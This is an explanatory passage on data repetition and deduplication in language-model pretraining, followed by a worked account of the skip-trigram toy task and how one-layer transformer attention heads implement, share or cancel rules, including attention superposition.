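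In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) trained a small linear model to classify points using labelled examples in its input. They generated new classification tasks at every step, and used different fixed seeds for training and validation to keep the two independent and make the runs reproducible. Their inputs were lists of 50 to 1,000 real numbers, so an exact match between training and validation inputs would almost certainly mean there was a mistake with the seeds.

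The repeat count also helps check that the draws are independent. If they are, a length-10 run should have about 53 matching pairs, give or take 7. With a restart every 1,000 steps, it would have about 11.5 million. A count of zero would also be suspicious, since independent draws would almost never produce it. At length 4, restarts do little harm because the 256,000 draws before the first restart already cover practically every sequence.

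### Do language models train on new text?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Models used to see the same text many times during this stage. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) listed 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset, for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT, and argued for a single pass through a larger dataset instead. In one comparison, a model with 45 million parameters took 65,000 steps to reach its best loss when it made ten passes through a small dataset, but only 20,000 steps to reach the same loss when all the text was new. Komatsuzaki also noted that in a single pass, the average loss over the last few batches is approximately the test loss, so a separate validation set isn't crucial.

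Three years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) relied on this equality in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, where they used the losses of over 400 models to work out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. They treated the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss because their runs used fewer tokens than the dataset contained.

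That condition compares totals, but the text came from six sources in fixed proportions, so a small source could repeat before most of a large one had been used. They trained their final model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and their main web collection 1.24 times, but used only 13% of the available computer code. From the proportions they give, about 9% of its training tokens were repeats. The assumption was nearly true for the runs behind the loss estimates, which were shorter, with at most 500 billion tokens. At that length, the same proportions give 1.2 passes through Wikipedia, which supplied 1% of the text, and less than half a pass through the web collection.

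Recent developers repeat text on purpose. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, had a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens for a training mix of 5.9 trillion, so they could have avoided repetition. Instead they used their code about three times on average and their mathematical web pages about 4.5 times. They ranked web pages by estimated quality, repeated the best up to seven times and left out many of the worst. In their tests this worked better than using each of the better pages once.

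Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe a similar recipe for Soofi S, a model with 30 billion parameters. For the first phase, they expanded about 16.35 trillion tokens into a pool of 23.05 trillion by copying good sources, so at least 29% of the pool was repetition. Most of the favoured sources appeared two to six times, and one collection of German web text appeared 8.4 times. The run used about 20 trillion tokens, which they correctly describe as less than one epoch of the pool, but the model could still see a text more than once because the pool contained copies. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), the developers made four full passes through about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text because they had earlier found that this could work better than a single pass through a larger but lower-quality collection.

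In these runs, the running training loss is no longer guaranteed to track the test loss, as it would be with fresh data. The two may still be close if the data repeats only a few times, but measuring how close requires held-out text. With many repeats, they diverge. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), validation loss began to rise after roughly 9 to 14 epochs while training loss kept falling.

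Changes in the data mixture also make the loss curve harder to interpret. In the Soofi S run, the training loss dropped sharply when the developers switched to higher-quality text and began to lower the learning rate. They attribute the drop to the change of data, so the loss on the earlier mixture may not have fallen as much. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the learning rate also makes it hard to judge a model in the middle of a run. To monitor their largest model, they averaged the parameters from four points 1,000 steps apart and evaluated the result.

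### Duplicates in web text

A single pass through a collection of web text can still contain repeats, because the web contains many copies. Ettinger and colleagues started their duplicate search with 38.7 billion web documents, of which 67% were exact copies. Of the remaining 12.8 billion, another 23% were near duplicates, such as the same article with a different header. Removing these copies and searching for repeated passages reduced the number of documents by 75%. Archives built by crawling the same sites repeatedly can contain an even larger share of copies. In a collection of German academic websites, *RefinedGAW* (2026) reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million distinct texts, a cut of 86%. *FLUX* (2026) combined two snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and discarded about 34% of the content as near duplicates.

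Those figures describe text before cleaning, but some published datasets also contained many copies. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted 38% of documents as duplicates in OSCAR and 49% in RedPajama, two collections for training language models. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that 3.04% of the examples in C4, a filtered web dataset, had near duplicates in the same dataset, compared with 13.63% in a news dataset and only 0.39% in one made from Wikipedia. Most groups of near duplicates in C4 were pairs, but one had 250,933 members.

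The duplication rate depends heavily on the source. Using the same method, *From Zero to Hero* (2026) removed 22.4% of an Armenian collection but only 0.9% of a Russian one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) removed near duplicates from a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, which reduced its size by only 0.225%. However, comparing whole documents misses partial copies. After this cleaning, 180 of 2,944 documents sampled for a held-out set still had at least half of their content in the training text, and the developers moved them back to the training set.

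Splitting a collection at random can put copies of the same document in both the training and test sets. The running training loss and the test loss may then agree closely, because a test document is about as likely as the next training document to have a copy in the training data. Both losses are lower than the loss on text that is really new. The same thing happened at length 4, to a greater extent. Removing test documents that have copies in the training set makes the test loss a better measure of performance on new text, but it can also make the two losses differ when the model hasn't changed.

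*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares clean held-out text with held-out text that overlaps unusually strongly with part of the training data. After one pass through that part, a small model with 50 million parameters had a loss 0.129 nats lower on the overlapping text than on the clean text. After 48 passes, the difference was 0.579 nats. A model that had never trained on that part still did 0.074 nats better on the overlapping text, so some of the difference comes from the text being easier. One earlier exposure therefore seems to lower the loss by roughly 0.05 nats. If one document in ten had a copy earlier in the run, the average loss would be only about 0.005 nats too low. Larger models may memorise more from one exposure, and this estimate does not apply to texts with thousands of copies.

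What counts as a repeat also depends on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compares the gradients from documents that have the same meaning but different wording, such as translations. In small models, the gradients were similar when the documents shared many words. As models became more capable, documents with the same meaning gave increasingly similar gradients, so training on a translation became more like repeating the original. Once a collection reached hundreds of billions of tokens, it also contained many more of these near-repeats in meaning than a simple trend predicted.

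Some recent training mixes contain a lot of reworded and translated text by design. Droste and colleagues included high-quality English web pages, reworded versions of such pages, and German machine translations of English pages from the same family of collections. A search for identical text would not match a page with its translation.

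## What is the skip-trigram task?

In the skip-trigram task, the data are random tokens that follow a few simple rules, and a small transformer has to learn the rules by predicting the next token. Counting repeats is much easier than in web text because the experimenter writes the program that generates the data.

### The pattern

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A skip-trigram has three tokens, with a gap of any length after the first. The notation [A]…[B] → [C] means that if A occurred earlier and B is the current token, C comes next. In English, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current word is "in", the next word is quite likely to be "mind", as in "keep the deadline in mind". In a toy task, the rule [0]…[4] → [9] means that once a 0 has appeared, a 9 follows every 4.

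Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, adapted the term from "skip-gram", an older idea in research on word meanings. They trained small transformers on ordinary text and found skip-trigrams in the weights. One was "Israel … K" → "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Many others copied an earlier word. If "Ralph" had appeared as a single token and the current token was a lone "R", the model raised the probability of "alph". In one model, 10 of the 12 attention heads seemed to mostly copy.

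More recently, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small network whose second-layer heads act as "skip-trigram-copiers". The network has to handle 12,800 classes with only eight such heads.

### A transformer with one layer

The simplest transformer that can learn a skip-trigram has one attention layer and no MLP layers. MLP layers are the other main component of a standard transformer and hold about two thirds of its parameters.

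The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. If $t_j$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the embedding is $x_j = W_E t_j$, where $W_E$ is a matrix learned in training. At this stage, each position holds information only about its own token.

Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. To predict what follows position $i$, a head gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a score:

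$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

The two vectors in this product are called the query and the key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

If one position out of ten has a score of 4 and the other nine have a score of 0, that position gets a weight of 0.86 and the others get 0.016 each.

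Each position also has a value vector, $W_V x_j$. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the embedding of the current token. After all the heads have done this, a matrix $W_U$ turns the sum into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into the probabilities $q_\theta$ from the first section. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. With 12 tokens, a token whose logit is 7 above each of the others has a probability of 0.99.

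Since the model only adds and multiplies after it has computed the attention weights, we can multiply everything out. For heads numbered $h$, the logits at position $i$ are

$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} a^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

This leaves out small corrections such as biases and layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues also set aside, and any information about position.

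The term before the sum is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. It can represent only bigrams, since it doesn't depend on any other token. In a model with no attention heads, the best it can do is match how often each token follows the current one.

The rest of the formula contains two tables for each head. The QK circuit decides which earlier tokens the head attends to:

$$W_E^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_E$$

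It has one entry for every pair of a current token and an earlier token, and that entry is the attention score. The OV circuit decides what an attended token adds to the prediction:

$$W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$$

The entries of the OV matrix measure how much an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) still describes QK as where a head attends and OV as what it reads and writes.

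To implement [0]…[4] → [9], a head needs a high QK entry for current token 4 and earlier token 0, and a high OV entry for earlier token 0 and next token 9. If the attention weight on 0 is 0.86, an OV entry of about 8.2 raises the logit of 9 by 7, which is enough to give 9 a probability of 0.99 if all the other logits are equal.

With 12 tokens, each table has 144 entries, few enough for a person to read them all. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, as in the models Elhage and colleagues studied, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. These can't all vary independently, because most of the heads pass information through only 64 numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models. This description is not exact, because earlier tokens compete for a head's attention.

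### The skip-trigram bug

A head stores each skip-trigram in two separate parts. It multiplies the attention weight from B to A by the OV entry from A to C and adds the product to the logit of C, and no part of the head depends on B and C together.

Suppose one head has to support both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" with weight 0.8 from both "in" and "at", and the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and "bay" are both 5. The head then correctly raises "mind" by 4 after "in" and "bay" by 4 after "at". But it also raises "bay" by 4 after "in" and "mind" by 4 after "at", so "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" become more likely. Elhage and colleagues call this a bug and often saw it in the heads they examined, though they think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall.

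Changing the numbers does not remove the problem. Write $a$ for the attention weights and $o$ for the OV entries. Then

$$(a_{\text{in}}\, o_{\text{bay}})(a_{\text{at}}\, o_{\text{mind}}) = (a_{\text{in}}\, o_{\text{mind}})(a_{\text{at}}\, o_{\text{bay}})$$

The left side multiplies the two unwanted increases, and the right side multiplies the two wanted ones. If both wanted increases are 4, the unwanted ones must multiply to 16. Halving the attention from "at" and doubling the OV entry for "bay" would reduce the increase for "keep … at mind" to 2, but raise the one for "keep … in bay" to 8. After "in", the head would then increase "bay" more than "mind".

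Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, explain the bug in a similar way. If "in" attends more to "keep", both "mind" and "bay" become more likely, and shifting the output of "keep" towards "mind" makes the model worse at predicting "keep … at bay". They propose a kind of attention whose score can depend on three tokens, so that "keep", "deadline" and "in" could together favour "mind" without making "bay" more likely whenever "in" follows "keep".

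In an ordinary transformer, the direct path can offset some of the error by making "bay" less likely after "in", whether or not "keep" has appeared. This does little harm to predictions in English, where "in bay" is rare anyway, but it does more if the tokens are random and every pair is common.

### The generator

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan built a task around this weakness for the toy experiment that Anthropic reported in May 2023. The three-token patterns they over-represented among the random tokens were skip-trigrams. They focused on OV-incoherent ones, which share the earlier token A but need different outputs for different current tokens B, as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head can't implement several of these without errors, because its OV circuit receives the earlier token but not the current one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023)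 explains that such rules force the model to split the task between heads, though two heads can be enough for many rules.

Here is a simplified generator with five rules that all start with 0. It produces sequences of 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 12.

```
rules = {1: 6, 2: 7, 3: 8, 4: 9, 5: 10}
sequence = [random token from 0 to 11]
while sequence has fewer than 12 tokens:
    current = last token in sequence
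    if current is in rules and 0 is in sequence:
        append rules[current]
    else:
        append a random token from 0 to 11
```

It might produce this sequence:

```
7  1  3  0  9  2  7  11  8  6  0  4
```

No 0 appears before the 1 near the start, so the 3 after it is random. The 2 comes after a 0, so the next token has to be 7. The final 4 would force a 9, but the sequence ends there. Of the 11 tokens the model has to predict, only the second 7 follows from a rule. On average, a sequence has 1.1 such tokens.

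In the previous section's run of 2.56 million draws, about one sequence in 2,800 would repeat an earlier one, so storing whole sequences would hardly help.

The May 2023 models had what Anthropic calls trivial embeddings and unembeddings. The simplest version gives each token its own coordinate, so $W_E$ and $W_U$ change nothing and the QK and OV circuits are just the head's weights. The direct path then only raises the current token's logit by a fixed amount, so it can't learn bigrams. A head has to learn them by attending to the current token.

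### The loss floor

The lowest possible loss follows from two simple cases. As *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) sets out for another synthetic task, the floor is 0 when the input determines the target, and ln K nats when K targets are equally likely. In the skip-trigram task, suppose that rules fix a share $q$ of the targets, and the rest are uniform over $V$ tokens. The floor is then

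$$L_{\min} = q \cdot 0 + (1-q)\ln V = (1-q)\ln V$$

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula for a task in which the answer is sometimes fixed and sometimes random.

If a model starts from the uniform guess, learning one of $k$ equally common rules removes a loss of $\ln V$ on a fraction $q/k$ of the targets, so the average loss falls by $(q/k)\ln V$. For the generator above, with $V = 12$, $k = 5$ and $q$ of about 0.1, this is about 0.05 nats per rule. Learning all five rules lowers the loss from 2.485 nats to its floor of 2.234. The floor is lower for longer sequences, because a 0 is more likely to have appeared already. At length 20, $q$ rises to 0.148 and the floor falls to 2.118 nats.

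The calculation assumes the generator always follows the rules. If it followed a rule only 90% of the time and chose a random token otherwise, the lowest achievable average loss on those targets would be 0.526 nats instead of 0.

A model can also lower its loss without looking back at all. In this generator, a 0 has already appeared about 27% of the time when the current token is one of 1 to 5, so 6 follows 1 more often than any other token does. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* also gives the floor for a model that can't tell the fixed cases from the random ones. If a share $\rho$ of the cases is fixed, it is

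$$-\alpha\ln\alpha - (V-1)\,\beta\ln\beta, \qquad \alpha = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{V}, \quad \beta = \frac{1-\rho}{V}$$

With $\rho = 0.27$, this is about 2.25 nats after the tokens 1 to 5. After the other tokens, the loss remains 2.485 nats.

| What the model has learned | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Nothing (equal probabilities everywhere) | 2.485 |
| How often each token follows each other token | 2.394 |
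| Two complete rules, with equal probabilities everywhere else | 2.384 |
| All five rules | 2.234 |

Learning the bigram frequencies alone gives more than a third of the possible reduction in loss, so a model with a loss of about 2.39 nats may have learned two rules, or only the bigram frequencies. If it learns the bigram frequencies first, fully learning each rule then lowers the loss by only about 0.03 nats. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can average the loss separately over the targets determined by each rule, and check what the model predicts after a 4 when no 0 has appeared.

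### What the experimenter gains

The complete list of rules in this task is known in advance, whereas with ordinary text, a researcher who finds a skip-trigram in the weights has to judge whether it reflects a real pattern in the language. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a follow-up on attention heads that jointly implement several skip-trigrams, lists its reliance on known patterns as a limitation, since the true patterns will probably be unknown outside toy models. Its models also had only one layer and no information about position, so what works on them may not work on a full language model.

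Knowing the floor makes it possible to tell whether a model has finished learning. If the loss stops above the floor, at 2.30 nats, the model has not learned all the structure in the data, and longer training or a different model might learn the rest. More complicated generators can also have known floors. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trains transformers on artificial languages with hidden grammatical structure, drawing a new batch at every step. It computes the floors exactly from the grammar's rules and trains each model long enough to reach its floor.

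The generator always supplies new examples, so the experimenter can compare the running training loss directly with these figures. No predictor that uses only the current token can get below 2.394 nats, and any predictor that reaches the floor must make the predictions that all five rules require. The model may still compute those predictions in an unexpected way.

Elhage and colleagues wondered how much skip-trigram bugs raised their models' loss but did not measure it. In this task, the increase can be calculated. Suppose a single head attends to 0 equally strongly from each of the tokens 1 to 5, with no help from the direct path or other heads. It has to make the same prediction after all five, so the best it can do is divide the probability equally between 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Its loss is then ln 5, or 1.609 nats, on every target that a rule determines. Even if the head doesn't raise the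 loss on other targets, the average loss is 0.163 nats above the floor.

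## How do small transformers solve the skip-trigram task?

A one-layer transformer with just two attention heads can follow many skip-trigrams that share the same earlier token. One head predicts as if the earlier token had appeared, and the other cancels the prediction when it hasn't. The loss curve doesn't show this mechanism, because every model at the loss floor makes the same predictions. Researchers had to examine the weights, and they came to doubt their first explanation.

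### Why one head is not enough

The rules [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5] are OV-incoherent. As the previous section showed, a single head that always attends fully to the 0 can only split the probability between the two outputs. The direct path can't help choose between 4 and 5, because it changes only the current token's own logit.

Dividing the head's attention doesn't solve the problem. Write $o_A(C)$ for the OV entry from an attended token A to a next token C. If the sequence so far is only a 1, the head can attend to nothing else. The next token is random, so 4 and 5 need equal logits, which means that $o_1(4) = o_1(5)$. In the same way, $o_2(4) = o_2(5)$. Now put a 0 in front. After 0 1, the logit of 4 exceeds the logit of 5 by

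$$a\,[\,o_0(4) - o_0(5)\,]$$

where $a$ is the attention weight on the 0. This weight is always positive, so the rule for 1 requires $o_0(4) > o_0(5)$. After 0 2, the same argument requires $o_0(5) > o_0(4)$. Both can't be true, so no single head reaches the loss floor.

A model with one head per rule avoids the conflict because each head attends to the 0 from only one current token and raises only one output. A model with fewer heads than rules needs another method.

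### The first explanation

In its May 2023 experiment, Anthropic trained models on more OV-incoherent rules than the models had heads, and concluded that the models put the rules in superposition. This term comes from work on how networks represent features, or properties of the input. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions aren't all perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. The researchers thought heads could share skip-trigrams in a similar way. In their diagrams of the trained weights, each rule involved at least two heads.

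*Gated Attention Blocks* illustrates the idea with two heads and three rules. Here is a version with numbers, where the third rule is [0]…[3] → [6]. When head X attends to the 0, it adds 20 to the logit of 4, −20 to the logit of 5 and 10 to the logit of 6. When head Y attends to the 0, it adds −20, 20 and 10 to the same logits. When a head doesn't attend to the 0, it attends to another token and adds nothing.

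| Current token, after an earlier 0 | Heads that attend to the 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 20 | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | Y | −20 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | X and Y | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The right token always leads by at least 10, so the model predicts it with almost complete certainty. After a 3, the two heads' effects cancel on 4 and 5 and reinforce each other on 6. Someone who studied only head X would see it raise 4 and, less strongly, 6, and could easily misread what it does. For this reason, the May 2023 report urged caution about interpreting heads in isolation.

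### Two heads that implement a condition

The researchers did not yet understand the algorithm their models used when they published this explanation. Tom Conerly, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah then studied a simpler model with two heads, and Anthropic published that model's algorithm in July 2023.

The predicting head always attends to the current token. It raises the logit of the token that would come next if the rule applied (4 after a 1, 5 after a 2), whether or not there has been a 0. The cancelling head attends to the 0 if there is one, in which case it adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and adds the exact negative of the predicting head's output.

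Suppose the predicting head adds 10 to the correct logit, all other logits are zero, and the vocabulary has 12 tokens. If the current token is 1, the result is as follows.

| Earlier 0? | Predicting head adds to 4 | Cancelling head adds to 4 | Logit of 4 | Probability of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.9995 |
| No | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.083 |

The first probability is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 11)$, which gives a loss of 0.0005 nats. The second is 1/12, the correct probability for a random token. The predicting head also has to offset the fixed amount that the direct path adds to the current token's own logit.

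Softmax never puts all the attention on one token, but the algorithm still works well. Suppose both heads give the current token a score of 5 and other tokens a score of 0, except that the cancelling head gives the token 0 a score of 10. If the sequence has no 0, the two heads have identical attention weights and opposite OV tables, so their outputs cancel exactly, including the contributions from other tokens. If the sequence has eleven different tokens, including 0, the predicting head adds about 9.4 to the right logit and the cancelling head removes less than 0.1, so the right token has a probability of about 0.999.

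Adding rules doesn't require more heads, because each new rule just adds one row to the predicting head's OV table and the negative of that row to the cancelling head's. The whole task therefore needs only a bigram table and a way to turn it off.

This solution is easy to miss in the weights. The OV entries that predict 4 belong to the current token, and the 0 matters only because it draws the cancelling head's attention away. A researcher looking for [0]…[1] → [4] would check the OV table for a connection from 0 to 4 and find an entry of zero.

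Trained models are less tidy than this. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah found that the two heads split the rules between them. Attention scores depend on the current token, so one head could, for example, predict after a 1 and cancel after a 2, while the other did the reverse.

After finding the algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. Their doubt seems to deserve more weight than the original claim, because the two heads cancel exactly, whereas superposition would leave some interference. The rules outnumber the heads only if each rule counts as a separate unit of computation, and the model doesn't have to compute them separately.

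Whether a model has to rely on interference depends on the width of its heads as well as their number. If a head has dimension 1, all its outputs are multiples of a single list of logits. As the current token varies, a predicting head with dimension 1 can favour at most two different next tokens, the one with the highest entry in the list and the one with the lowest, so it can't support three rules with different outputs. The arrangement with heads X and Y can, and *Gated Attention Blocks* includes a hand-built model of this type with heads of dimension 1.

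### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

In OV-incoherent rules, the current token varies and the earlier token stays the same. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (Greenspan and Wynroe, 2023) reverses this with a task in which the current token is always 0 when there is something to predict, and the answer depends on two earlier tokens together.

The tokens run from 0 to 11. In noise examples, the sequence and its target are random tokens from 5 to 11. In signal examples, the sequence ends in 0 and contains exactly two tokens from 1 to 4, which may be the same. Each of the ten possible pairs has its own target, regardless of order. For instance, the target is 3 for the pair 1 and 4, and 7 for the pair 3 and 3.

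A one-layer model with two heads of dimension 5 learned to solve the task perfectly. Each head attended almost entirely to one signal token, which it selected by a fixed priority order. Head X attended to a 2 if the sequence contained one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. Head Y had the opposite order of 1, 4, 3, 2. Because the orders are opposite, the two heads together always attend to both signal tokens. If both heads had X's order, they would both attend to the 3 in a sequence containing 3 and 4, and the 4 would have no effect on the prediction.

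The order also carries information. If head X attends to a 3, there can't be a 2 in the sequence, so it doesn't need to raise the answer for 2 and 3. In outline, the heads raise the answers for these pairs:

| Token attended to | Head X raises the answers for | Head Y raises the answers for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+1 | 1+1, 1+2, 1+3, 1+4 |
| 2 | 1+2, 2+2, 2+3, 2+4 | 2+2 |
| 3 | 1+3, 3+3, 3+4 | 2+3, 3+3 |
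| 4 | 1+4, 4+4 | 2+4, 3+4, 4+4 |

For a sequence containing 3 and 4, head X attends to the 3 and head Y to the 4. Only the answer for 3+4 is on both heads' lists. If each head adds 10 to the logit of every answer on its list, the right answer gets a logit of 20 and four others get 10, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9998. The table works for all ten pairs.

Greenspan and Wynroe called this computation in superposition, but they found that one head could solve the task if its dimension was at least 4. Such a head can attend equally to both signal tokens. For each token, it could add 60 to the answer for that token paired with itself and 40 to the answers for its three other pairs. These amounts are halved when each token gets half of the attention, so a sequence containing 3 and 4 gives 40 to the right answer, 30 to 3+3 and 4+4, and at most 20 to any other. A repeated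 token gives 60 to the right answer and at most 40 to any other.

This simple solution was the basis of the main criticism of Greenspan and Wynroe's interpretation. Superposition usually means that a model stores or computes more things than it has components for. A wide enough head can do the whole task alone, so two such heads are only sharing work. One of the two authors later agreed that distributed work and interference between heads are not enough for true superposition. The author still found the reversed preferences interesting, because two-head models learned them even when their heads were wide enough for the simpler method. Two heads of dimension 1 could also solve the task perfectly, which the simple one-head method doesn't explain. With dimensions below 3, some models split their attention between signal tokens in a way that Greenspan and Wynroe found much harder to interpret.

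### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot predict

All these solutions depend on tokens competing for a head's attention. Elhage and colleagues' description of a one-layer attention-only transformer as a combination of bigrams and skip-trigrams leaves this competition out. A task with only four strings shows the difference:

```
A C Q T
A D Q F
B C Q F
B D Q T
```

The model has to predict the last letter from the first three. Knowing only the first letter leaves T and F equally likely, and so does knowing only the second.

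Suppose that each earlier letter contributes a fixed amount to the prediction, as in a sum of skip-trigrams. Let $u$ be the first letter's contribution to the logit of T minus the logit of F, $v$ the second letter's contribution, and $c$ the contribution of Q. The four strings require

$$u_A + v_C + c > 0, \qquad u_B + v_D + c > 0$$

$$u_A + v_D + c < 0, \qquad u_B + v_C + c < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that $u_A + u_B + v_C + v_D + 2c$ is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of contributions satisfies all four inequalities. If the strings are equally common, the lowest average loss for such a model is ln 2, no better than guessing between T and F.

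A transformer with two heads can predict all four strings. When attending from Q, head X gives B a score of 10, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q a score of −10. If the string contains B, almost all the attention goes to it, and the head adds nothing to the output. Otherwise, the head attends to the second letter and makes T more likely if that letter is C, or F if it is D. Head Y does the same with A and B swapped and T and F swapped.

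| String so far | Head X attends to | Head X raises | Head Y attends to | Head Y raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | C | T | A | nothing |
| A D Q | D | F | A | nothing |
| B C Q | B | nothing | C | F |
| B D Q | B | nothing | D | T |

Head X gives C the same score in both strings that contain it, but the attention weight on C is almost 1 after an A and almost 0 after a B. A fixed skip-trigram contribution can't change like this. One of the framework's authors accepted the example and described it as skip-trigrams competing for attention. On this view, the QK and OV tables remain the right description, but a high score for one token can draw attention away from another. To tell what a single entry in the QK table does, a researcher therefore has to compare it with the others and know which tokens tend to occur together.

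Similar competition occurs in a real language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules behind the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They split each head's output into features and found that around 100 skip-trigram-like rules described most features well. One feature, for example, became active when "then" followed an earlier "If". They also found distractors, tokens that attract more attention than the one in the rule. Sequences that contained both the rule's tokens and a distractor tended to activate the feature less. Distractors already affected more than a quarter of the features in the first layer.

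### Giving each rule its own head

If several heads share a rule, replacing them with heads that don't share rules can make the model easier to read. *Gated Attention Blocks*, by Chris Mathwin and colleagues, tries this on the five rules of the generator in the previous section. They trained a one-layer model with four heads and switched off every combination of heads. They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the model still ranked the right token first when any or all of the other heads were off. Four of the rules passed this test. The fifth, [0]…[4] → [9], was spread across all four heads.

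They then trained a new attention block with eight heads to reproduce the old block's outputs. Each new head has a gate for every pair of positions:

$$g^h_{ij} = \mathrm{clamp}(q^h_i\, k^h_j,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Head $h$ computes the number $q^h_i$ from the current token and the number $k^h_j$ from the earlier token. The clamp turns negative products into 0 and products above 1 into 1. The head multiplies its usual attention weight by this gate, so when the gate is 0, the head passes on no information from that position.

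A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair of positions:

$$\Big(\sum_h (g^h_{ij})^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate, about 1.59 for two half-open gates, and about 2.52 for four gates each a quarter open, although the gates add up to 1 in each case. Training could otherwise lower the penalty by making all the block's gates tiny and its other weights huge, so the researchers normalised the value and output weights.

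The new block was trained for 1,000 epochs on a fixed dataset of 100,000 prompts, each 11 tokens long. Every rule then passed the test for a single head. The method also worked on a model with two heads and three rules, and on one with three heads and four rules.

It is less clear how much of this came from the gates. Even without gates, eight heads are more than enough for each of five rules to have its own, and some of the new heads appeared to do nothing. The researchers did not thoroughly compare their block with an ordinary one of the same size or with a gated one trained without the penalty. They also didn't work out how the original models encoded the rules, and they noticed that these models did not always attend fully to the 0. The new block may reach the same outputs by a different method, in which case studying its heads would reveal little about the original ones.

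The penalty also applies only to heads that attend to the same earlier token from the same position. In Greenspan and Wynroe's model, the two heads usually attend to different tokens, so the penalty might not change their arrangement. The penalty has no effect on work shared between layers.

### Attention superposition after the toy task

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model with a stronger case for superposition. The researchers started with five "true" heads, each with its own attention patterns and fixed random OV weights, and trained a model to imitate them with only two heads. The model received the five attention patterns as input and learned to mix them into two. It used the same mixture for the OV weights.

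A short calculation shows why this forces the heads to interfere. Let $A_i$ be the attention pattern of true head $i$, $W_i$ its OV weights, $X$ the input, and $m_i$ the two numbers that say how much of it goes into each new head. The two new heads together produce

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X W_j$$

Only the terms with $i = j$ are useful. The others combine one head's attention pattern with another head's OV weights. Making $m_i$ and $m_j$ perpendicular would remove these unwanted terms, but five nonzero vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another. If the patterns and OV weights are mostly zeros, the unwanted terms are often zero too, so an imperfect representation of all five heads can still work.

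The trained mixtures formed a geometric arrangement much like those in earlier toy models of feature superposition. The researchers mostly saw no superposition when the OV weights were not sparse. However, the model didn't have to learn where to attend, and learning that is what made the two-head algorithm possible.

Heads also share work in a toy regression task. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains transformers to fit several linear relationships from examples in the input. With two relationships and three heads, one head had positive weights, one had negative weights, and the third was negative for one relationship and positive for the other. For skip-trigrams, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* offers preliminary evidence of superposition in the two-layer network whose skip-trigram-copying heads appear late in training.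 Those heads gave the correct token an average attention weight of only about 0.8.

In real language models, the evidence for superposition across heads is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for attention layers in an 18-layer model, using 100,000 features that each moved information with its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. The researchers considered this moderate evidence for superposition. In a related test, a single set of features covering two layers needed only about half as many active features as separate sets for each layer, which suggests that computation is spread across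 layers too.

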